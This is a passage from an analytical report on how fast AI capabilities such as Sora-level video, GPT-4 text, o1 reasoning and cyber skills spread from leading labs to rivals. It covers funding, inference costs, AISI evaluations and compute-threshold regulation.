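| Short-video platforms | Kuaishou, ByteDance | 2 |
| Large technology firms | Google, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, NVIDIA | 5 |

Many of these models were well below Sora's level, and Runway and Pika had entered the market before the preview.

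Far fewer companies could try to match GPT-4. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training it had cost more than $100 million. By a rough count, ten rivals could have paid for a similar run that year. Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had large profits from other businesses, and the start-ups Anthropic and Inflection had each raised more than a billion dollars. Within a year of GPT-4's launch, only Google, Anthropic and Inflection had clearly trained a model on anything near its scale, and Inflection's largest run was about half the size of GPT-4's.

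Video start-ups began with much less money. Luma announced a $43 million funding round in January 2024, five months before it released Dream Machine. Blasting News' *Runway raccoglie 315 milioni di dollari per i suoi modelli AI* (2026) lists funding rounds for Runway totaling about $200 million up to mid-2023. A $100 million training run would have used about half of that.

The largest sums came after these companies had caught up with Sora. The revenue figures in the table are annual run rates, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

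| Company | Funding round | Valuation | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | $900 million, November 2025 | Over $4 billion | Not published |
| Runway | $315 million, February 2026 | $5.3 billion | Over $200 million, September 2026 |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | RMB 19 billion ($2.8 billion), July 2026 | $18 billion | $500 million, March 2026 |
| Higgsfield | $400 million, August 2026 | $5.4 billion | $700 million, August 2026 |

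Runway's valuation doubled with that round, according to Dünya's *Video üreten Runway 5,3 milyar dolar değerlemeye ulaştı*, and 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元* reports that its run rate grew by over $40 million in the second quarter of 2026. Luma's main investor was Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* describes Luma's plan to run its models on Saudi computers. Higgsfield's run rate had been only $20 million a year earlier, according to *Higgsfield Series B* (Dina, 2026). But Higgsfield sells tools that rely largely on other companies' models, so its success shows demand for AI video and doesn't mean that another company is trying to match the leader.

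New companies were still entering the field in October 2026. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* mentions an AI film company that Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg is starting with the former head of OpenAI's Sora app. This later money can't have shortened the first lag, though the hope of attracting it may have encouraged investors in 2024.

### What more attempts do to the lag

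Suppose each company has the same chance p of matching the leader in any quarter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n companies succeeds in that quarter is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

and the average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ P quarters. If p is 10%, the number of companies makes a large difference:

| Companies trying | Chance of a match in a quarter | Average wait |
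|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 27% | 11 months |
| 12 | 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> = 72% | 4 months |

These waits are very close to the lags for a public product, which were 331 days after GPT-4 and 118 days after Sora. The match is partly a coincidence of assuming that p is 10%. If p were 20%, the waits would be about six months and three months.

Real attempts are not independent either, and extra entrants help much less when they all depend on the same missing idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an essential idea is still missing and every company fails. Otherwise, each company has a 20% chance of succeeding in the first quarter. Each company's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of twelve companies succeeds that quarter is 47%, compared with 72% if their attempts were independent. With three companies, the chance is 24% instead of 27%.

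Video developers share people and investors as well as ideas. Kling's technical architect, Zhang Di, joined Alibaba in late 2025 and led development of its rival model, HappyHorse, according to CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round*. Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop video models, also bought small stakes in Kling.

Leaving the start-ups out of the record gives an estimate of their effect without assuming any probabilities. Google would still have been the first to demonstrate a comparable model, 89 days after the Sora preview. The first comparable public product would probably have been Kling, which Kuaishou opened to users worldwide on 24 July 2024, 160 days after the preview. The start-ups therefore brought the first product forward by about six weeks. Even without them, the product lag would have been less than half of GPT-4's.

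Google itself responded to Sora three times as fast as it had to GPT-4. Its earlier work on video is a better explanation for this than the number of entrants, which also cannot explain why a single company responded faster.

o1 fits the argument from numbers reasonably well. Any company with a strong language model could afford to try adding reasoning to it, and by 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot had released reasoning models. Like Sora, o1 was cheap enough for several companies to try imitating it at once.

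### Customers for short clips

Advertisers and film-makers could use short clips even when many contained mistakes, because advertisements and dramas consist mostly of short shots and an editor can throw away the bad clips. The clips also replace filming, which is expensive.

Kuaishou's Kling earns revenue from businesses that use its programming interface (API) and from professional creators who subscribe, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Its annualized revenue run rate reached $100 million in March 2025, ten months after launch. By December, Kling had more than 60 million users and over 30,000 business customers. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026) lists marketing, e-commerce, film, short plays, animation and games among the ways they use it. Two advertisements made with Kling won one silver and two bronze awards at the Cannes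 Lions advertising festival in 2026.

AI video also brings Kuaishou advertising revenue, which a company that only sells a video generator does not get. Some of it comes from short dramas, serials with brief episodes that people watch on their phones. AI makes them cheaper to produce, and their producers buy advertising on Kuaishou to find an audience. 每经网 reports that the average daily number of active short dramas on the app had more than quadrupled since January 2026, and that marketing spending by the industry that includes them had more than doubled in a year. Kuaishou also gives merchants tools that generate video advertisements, and Kuaishou (2025) attributed a 14% rise in its advertising revenue mainly to AI.

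Despite the demand, Kling had lost about RMB 2.4 billion over two years, according to a report cited by CIW. Its growth also slowed. Kuaishou (2026) announced that Kling's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than RMB 850 million, over three times as much as a year earlier. But at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $500 million a year, the same as the run rate in March. DoNews reports that brokers expected no growth in the third quarter either, though Kuaishou's chief executive said sales rose after the full launch of Kling 4.0 in October.

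Kuaishou could keep spending because its app still made money from advertising and live streaming, but by late 2026 the spending was contributing to a loss. Kuaishou (2026) reported a third-quarter loss of RMB 959 million, compared with a profit of RMB 4.5 billion a year earlier. Advertising and live streaming had both shrunk, while the company was investing more in Kling. It planned to spend RMB 26 billion on equipment and other long-term assets in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. ByteDance, its main domestic competitor, planned to spend about RMB 200 billion, according to DoNews. DoNews also claims, without giving a source, that Seedance had reached nearly 95% of the short-drama industry.

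### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. It closed the app and website on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. The company also dropped its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of their licensing deal, but a source told Axios that no money had changed hands before the deal ended.

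OpenAI said it was narrowing its focus and that demand for computing power was growing. In a statement to The Verge, reproduced by the human-rights organization BHRRC, a spokesperson said the Sora research team would continue working on "world simulation research to advance robotics". A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Axios adds a reason OpenAI did not give, which is that Sora had drawn complaints about deepfakes and dead celebrities, and closing it removed a legal risk before a possible stock-market listing.

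The *Wall Street Journal* reported, apparently from people inside the company, that the Sora app's daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below half a million. OpenAI moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, which was to power its coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarizes the report, says that the Sora team had proposed training another video model, but the company decided it would cost too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* attributes the change mainly to competition from Anthropic, which was concentrating on coding and business customers.

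### Why video is expensive to generate

Training a competitive video model was relatively cheap, but generating clips is expensive because the model repeats a compute-intensive attention calculation over the whole clip at every denoising step.

Open-Sora 2.0's five-second clip shows how much arithmetic this takes. The network has 11 billion parameters, and one pass over the clip's 76,032 tokens needs about two operations per parameter for each token:

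2 × 11 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 76,032 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP

Attention comes on top of this. For each layer, it takes about four operations for every pair of tokens, multiplied by the width of the network (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). With 57 layers and a width of 3,072, which is FLUX's layout, that comes to

4 × 76,032<sup>2</sup> × 3,072 × 57 ≈ 4.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP

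One pass therefore takes about 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, most of it for attention. With 50 denoising steps and two predictions in each, the clip takes about 100 passes and 5.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 35% of its peak speed would need about 27 minutes, or roughly 90 cents at $2 an hour.

By the same count, a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. The clip takes 700 times as much arithmetic, even though the language model has 37 times as many parameters. The difference in cost is smaller, because language models use chips less efficiently when they generate one token at a time. At OpenAI's published prices, a ten-second Sora 2 clip cost about 100 times as much as a 1,000-token answer from GPT-4o.

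Longer clips cost more per second of video to generate, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. A ten-second clip would take about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a five-second one. OpenAI therefore had good reason to sell clips shorter than the minute-long ones it had shown in February 2024.

Developers can reduce these costs by compressing the video more or by training the model to use fewer steps. In September 2025, Kuaishou said that Kling 2.5 Turbo cut its users' cost per video by nearly 30%. In January 2026, Luma AI announced a version of its Ray3 model that was four times faster and a third of the price per second. These are the companies' own claims, and the lower prices may partly reflect competition.

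### Conflicting estimates of Sora's running cost

OpenAI has not published what Sora cost to run, and outside estimates differ by a factor of 15. The highest comes from Forbes in November 2025. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, had estimated that a ten-second clip took 40 minutes of GPU time in total. At just under $2 an hour, that is about $1.30, as Windows Central explains. Dataconomy (2025) describes the rest of the calculation, in which Forbes assumed that a quarter of the 4.5 million people who had downloaded the app each posted ten videos a day:

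4,500,000 × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $15 million a day

The cost per clip is plausible, since it is not far from what Open-Sora 2.0's arithmetic implies. The number of clips is probably much too high. If the app had at most about a million users a day, each would have had to make 11 clips daily. At the time of the closure, users could make only about five free clips a day, although the limit may have been higher in the first weeks. If a million people had made all five, OpenAI would have spent $6.5 million a day.

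The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure is much lower. Kotaku quotes the *Journal* as reporting that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day", according to one person familiar with the matter. This is a loss, so OpenAI would have spent more than that if Sora brought in any money. The figure could easily be right for the later months, since half a million users making one or two clips a day would cost about a million dollars a day at Mathivanan's price.

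Some calculations combine these estimates in misleading ways. Reyes (2026) claims in *OpenAI Killed a $1 Billion Disney Deal to Free Up GPUs* that Sora cost $1,304 for every dollar it earned. But he divides Forbes's cost estimate for the busiest period by average revenue over the app's whole life. His revenue figure, $2.1 million, also counts only in-app purchases and leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which provided most of Sora's income.

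OpenAI probably lost money on Sora, but the size of the loss is weak evidence about whether video generation can be profitable. OpenAI gave clips away to people who used the app for entertainment, whereas Kuaishou sold many of its clips to professionals. OpenAI might also have closed Sora even at a profit if it could earn more by using the same chips for coding.

### Did the leading laboratories neglect video?

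Sora's rivals may have caught up quickly because the leading laboratories were spending most of their computing power on language models. The Next Web makes a version of this argument about 2026, describing Chinese companies as filling a gap left by American ones. It notes that OpenAI had closed Sora and that Anthropic had never made a video generator.

OpenAI's record supports part of the argument. The company released Sora almost ten months after previewing it, and announced Sora 2 nine months after that. During those 19 months it also released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI would probably have moved faster on video if video had been its top priority.

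But neglect after February 2024 can't explain how quickly rivals first caught up, because they were matching the version of Sora that OpenAI had already shown. Low priority could matter only if OpenAI had spent too little on Sora before the preview, which would have made that version easier to match. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, because estimates of Sora's training compute are so uncertain.

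The o1 case also counts against the argument, because DeepSeek caught up in about four months even though reasoning was central to OpenAI's plans. A lag can therefore be short even when the leader has not lost interest.

The low priority American laboratories gave video should do more to explain who led later. If it explains the Chinese lead of 2026, that lead should have grown as American laboratories withdrew, and a laboratory that kept investing in video should have stayed near the front. Google kept investing and did stay near the front, although it briefly fell behind ByteDance and Alibaba in the spring.

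Closing Sora did not create the Chinese lead in video generation, although OpenAI could have been neglecting video well before it left. In August 2025, more than seven months before OpenAI decided to close Sora, Chinese models already held 14 of the top 20 places on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard, according to The Information. ByteDance had first and third place, Google had second, fourth and sixth, and Sora was tenth.

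Focusing on video was not enough to secure a high place in the same ranking. Runway and Luma concentrated on video, yet their listed models placed 22nd and 24th. Those models were old by then, but the companies also had far less money than Google or ByteDance. The Chinese leaders, ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, also develop language models. They seem to have had enough money for both, or better reasons than OpenAI to spend it on video. ByteDance, for example, owns the apps on which people watch the generated videos.

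Rivals' speed in catching up may have been a reason for OpenAI to give video a low priority, as well as a result of it. By the time OpenAI closed Sora, Sora 2 Pro was 19th on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, and industry sources quoted by The Verge said that Sora had fallen behind its competitors. Training another model would have been expensive and might have put OpenAI ahead for only a few months.

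## Which capabilities are hard to keep exclusive

OpenAI was the only company with Sora-level video for about three months, and the only one with o1-level reasoning for two to four months. Google's lead in video with sound and ByteDance's lead with Seedance 2.0 were also short. Of these five leads, only OpenAI's with GPT-4 lasted longer, so a general explanation has to include what was different about GPT-4.

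### Five cases compared

The table scores each case on the five parts of the usual explanation, with one point for a "yes" and half a point for a "partly". A higher total should go with a shorter lag, which is the time until a rival first showed a comparable model.

| Case | Cheap for followers | Published method | Usable data | Lenient judging | Many entrants | Total | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
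| Sora-level video | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.5 | 89 days |
| Video with native audio | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 133 days |
| Seedance 2.0-level video | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3.5 | At most 57 days |
| o1-level reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | 2.5 | 69 to 130 days |
| GPT-4-level text | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | 1.5 | 267 days |

These scores are rough judgements. The cost scores for native audio and Seedance 2.0 are little more than guesses, because the leading developers have not published what they spent.

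Developers could add built-in audio to a video model they already had, much as DeepSeek added reasoning to a language model. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes an open model whose developers took the picture half from a finished video model and trained only the audio half from scratch.

Joining two finished models worked less well. *Ovi* (2025), the paper on Character.AI's open model, describes an earlier project, UniVerse-1, that connected Alibaba's Wan 2.1 to a music generator. The developers had to add layers to the shallower network to match the deeper one, and a music generator was a poor substitute for a general audio model. The Ovi model instead uses twin networks for picture and sound. *VA-Judger* (2026) lists eight open projects of this kind as of August 2026, but most of them, including Ovi, came out after OpenAI had matched Google with Sora 2.

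One rival took 133 days to offer good sound, and most companies took longer. According to *AI Video With Audio* (2026), a guide by the software vendor invideo, native audio took fourteen months to spread from one model to nearly all the leading ones. In ByteDance's own tests of video made from a still image, reported in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), Seedance scored 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 on three measures of sound, while Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6 scored about 2.2 to 2.6. The two trailed Seedance by more on sound than on picture.

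Seedance 2.0 had the shortest lead. ByteDance officially unveiled it on 12 February 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral* (2026). By 10 April, HappyHorse-1.0 had overtaken it in Artificial Analysis's blind votes, according to Yicai Global (2026). Outsiders then only suspected that HappyHorse-1.0 was Alibaba's.

Data gets only half a point for Seedance 2.0 because ByteDance may have had better material than its rivals. In ECNS's *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (2026), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, partly credits the company's short-video platforms, which give it extensive data on visual styles and what users like. Any advantage this gave ByteDance did not hold Alibaba back for long.

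The totals correctly identify GPT-4 as the slowest case but don't rank the other four correctly. o1 scored two points lower than Sora but spread about as fast, and Seedance 2.0's rivals caught up faster than its middling score would predict. Cost and the number of entrants are the only factors that separate GPT-4 from all the fast cases. GPT-4's followers had as much usable data as those of Sora or o1, o1's tests were as strict as GPT-4's, and OpenAI disclosed less about o1's method than about GPT-4's.

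The number of entrants is closely linked to how much a follower still has to spend. The cases suggest that a capability is hard to keep exclusive when several rivals already have most of what they need to match it. Google was in that position because of its earlier video models, DeepSeek because of V3, and Alibaba because of its earlier Wan models. By contrast, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, its rivals still had to pay for most of the training compute they needed to match it.

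Strict evaluation can even help a developer catch up faster, because the automatic checks that expose false claims also provided the rewards for training DeepSeek-R1. Video developers have no such check for whether a clip is convincing.

### How far five cases can go

If each of the five factors lengthens or shortens a baseline lag by a fixed number of days, there are six unknowns and only five lags to work them out from, so infinitely many combinations would fit the table perfectly. The factors also vary together. For example, no case combines a high cost with many entrants, so the table cannot separate their effects.

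GPT-4 is also the oldest of the five cases. AI companies had more money, more chips and more experienced staff in each later year, which could have shortened the lag for any capability. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data showing that the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. If GPT-4 had appeared in 2025, rivals might have matched it much sooner.

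The five cases are not independent, since OpenAI led in three of them and Google, Alibaba and ByteDance appear in several. They also include only capabilities that another developer matched. A capability that one company had kept to itself would have no lag to measure, and leaving such capabilities out makes exclusivity look harder to keep than it is.

### How GPT-3 spread

An older case helps separate the effects of cost from those of publication. OpenAI published GPT-3's method in 2020, yet outside researchers waited 23 months for an equally good model they could download. Ben Cottier studied this for Rethink Priorities in 2022 by comparing nine language models, including GPT-3. He called seven of them GPT-3-like, meaning roughly that they had a similar design and purpose, had used at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and were at least about as capable.

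Cottier was 85% confident that only companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or their partners, had built models like GPT-3 in the first two years after its release. The cost of building one still fell quickly, according to his estimates for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate copy of it.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
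| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about a seventh as much for the final run, partly because its chips were up to six times as efficient. Published methods and free software had also made the work easier. A team with $10 million for computing could afford some failures, and Cottier thought it would need only about four people with relevant experience. A team with $2 million could afford very few failures, so only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill to succeed on that budget.

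DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratories, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computing power. Cottier concluded that they had mainly lacked the insight that large language models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken about six months to discover this, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. Google's quick response to Sora fits this pattern.

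Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade", in which releasing datasets, smaller models and software tools makes it easier to build the large model. Open-Sora 2.0, which uses components released by others, is a clear example from video.

One of his conclusions fits video less well. He estimated that the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much in computing as developing it, so he thought anyone trying to limit the spread of such models should concentrate on development. For video, the costs are closer to the reverse. At 90 cents a clip, the rough cost calculated for Open-Sora 2.0, generating about 1.4 million clips would cost as much as training ByteDance's Seaweed-7B, and a popular service could reach that number within days. Running costs therefore limit large video services more than training costs do.

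In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, Cottier expected his conclusions about how models spread to change for later models. He predicted with 70% confidence that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models, and OpenAI did disclose less in its reports on GPT-4 and o1. But DeepSeek and Alibaba later published both methods and weights, so secrecy at the leading American laboratories did not stop capabilities from spreading.

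### A fixed level and a moving leader

Matching what a leader has already shown is easier than catching up with the leader, because the leader goes on improving. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of both. A company invests i dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations b that buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

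b = f<sub>h</sub>(i) and p = f<sub>a</sub>(b), so p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Over time, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more companies can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the leader as much as anyone.

Better chips and better algorithms together can lower costs very quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that chips for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months. Combined, these gains cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. This is close to the drop they report in the test's actual cost, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

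Suppose a leader can spend ten times as much as a follower, and efficiency triples every year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years, by the waiting-time formula, but the leader has improved by the same factor by then and is still 2.1 years ahead. If the leader also triples its spending each year and the follower does not, the follower will match the level the leader reaches a year from now 3.1 years after the leader does. In both examples capabilities keep spreading to the follower, but it never catches up.

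MiniMax's H3 and ByteDance's Seedance models illustrate the difference. The table lists each model's limits, as reported by ByteDance Seed and in The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* and *China's MiniMax H3*. Users supply reference material to give the model an example of a face, a movement or a voice.

| | Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | MiniMax H3, 31 July 2026 | Seedance 2.5, 31 July 2026 |
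|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Reference videos | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reference audio clips | 3 | 3 | 10 |

MiniMax's H3 had exactly the same limits as Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance had unveiled less than six months earlier. But ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on the same day as H3, so MiniMax had matched the limits of ByteDance's older model but not its newest one.

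A follower can catch up if the leader approaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement is impossible or no longer useful. Their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Short video clips may be approaching such a ceiling, at least for casual viewers, since Arena's voters did not prefer Seedance 2.5 to Seedance 2.0.

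Developers still have plenty of room to improve on harder tasks. *ORAV* (2026) presents 380 tasks that require a model to combine between two and ten references, such as one person's face, another person's dance and a third person's voice. The five leading systems it covers often failed by copying too much from a reference. For instance, a system given a video as a guide to movement might reproduce the original dancer and background instead of the ones the user asked for. A developer that solved this problem would have a real advantage over one that only matched Seedance 2.0's picture quality.

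Pilz and colleagues expected the companies that spend most on computing to discover new capabilities first. Developments in video since 2024 have only loosely matched this expectation. OpenAI had far more money than Luma or Runway but gave up its position in video because it preferred to use its chips for other products. Pilz and colleagues had assumed that a company with more resources would spend them on the capability in question. Their explanation of how leaders can keep customers without better technology may be more useful. Leaders can build a video model into products people already use, as ByteDance did when it added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

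### Hacking as a test outside video

If remaining cost determines the lag, a strictly tested capability outside video should also spread quickly when several companies already have a suitable model to build on. Computer hacking is a good test of this, because a hacking task has a definite outcome and by 2026 several Chinese companies had strong language models they could train further.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these companies' open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The two open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

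One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

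The other kind was a simulated network that the model had to attack from start to finish without help. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Here GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the separate tasks because it has fewer simulated networks.

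The lag of four to seven months in hacking is much shorter than the 16 months open models needed to match GPT-4 and shorter than the nearly ten they needed after Sora, but longer than the two to four months after o1. Video therefore did not spread unusually fast by this measure either. Followers in hacking also matched short tasks before long ones, as Luma did in video with its five-second clips.

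The test supports the account but is not fully independent of the o1 case. A model that is good at programming and working through long problems will probably also be good at hacking, so AISI may have measured the spread of general ability rather than hacking skill specifically. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also did little to optimize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

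The gap may also widen after a large advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test in which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, to see how far each model could get towards a working attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

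That result does not contradict a lag of four to seven months. Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights at the end of July, less than four months after the April jump. But the result shows why a lag measured in a quiet period is a poor guide to the lag in the next period.

### What compute thresholds catch

Some governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", whose developers have extra duties. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that such a rule is appealing because training compute is a useful indicator of what a model can do.

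A lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines made it an indicative test for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

At $2 per GPU-hour, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP costs about $160,000 and 10<sup>25</sup> about $16 million. Even Open-Sora 2.0 is just above the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold, which therefore covers nearly all the competitive video models whose compute is known. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold covers very few. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above it by mid-2025, only Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 generate video, and those three estimates are speculative. Kling and Seedance may also be above it.

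If those estimates are right, the upper threshold covers OpenAI's Sora but not most of the models that made Sora's capabilities widely available. The same happened with reasoning models, as Epoch AI believes that o1 was probably above the threshold, but DeepSeek's R1 was well below it. A threshold can therefore cover the company that first shows a capability but not the companies that spread it.

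Lowering the threshold would catch more followers but also many harmless models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The number of models above any fixed threshold also rises quickly. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators therefore have to supervise more and more models or keep raising the threshold, which exempts more followers each time.

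Defenders of thresholds reply that the rules are meant for general capability. A video generator can produce a fake speech or copy a film character, but it can't plan a cyberattack, and governments can deal with deepfakes and copyright infringement through other laws. On this view, a rule about systemic risk should exempt most video models.

Pilz and colleagues make the fullest argument for focusing on large computing projects. If the worst risks come from the most capable models, and those models need the most computing power, supervising a few large companies addresses those risks "at least for a time". Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a company can run, so control over large data centres could help governments stop harmful use quickly.

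The first models to match GPT-4 were Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI estimates that all three were trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 then reached GPT-4's level with about a third of that amount, so a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP identified the companies with GPT-4-level text capabilities for at most 21 months.

Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may never need much compute. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. For these capabilities, and for any that followers can match with little compute, a regulator would have to test what models can do, as AISI does for hacking. Testing takes more work than counting operations, and the regulator has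 to know which capability to look for. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which new models to test first.

### Using the lag to prepare

If a government can't stop a capability from spreading, it can use the time before others have it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues propose that the largest developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. Defenders can then use the most advanced models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. AISI similarly describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for network defenders.

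If open models still trailed by four to seven months, one that could match the April 2026 models at hacking would arrive between August and November 2026, which leaves little time to prepare. Finding a flaw is also only part of the work, since every organization that uses the faulty software has to install the repair. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has therefore urged organizations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. They can do both without knowing exactly when the next open model will appear.

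Preparation also works better against some dangers than others. A company can repair a known software flaw, but defenders with a very capable protein model may still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. For capabilities that favour the attacker this strongly, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development itself, or control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Restrictions on development would be harder to enforce the more cheaply followers can match the capability.

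A leader can try to lengthen the preparation time by delaying publication or release. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, and thought this probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. OpenAI's delay in releasing Sora gained less time, because Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone about six months before Sora went on sale.
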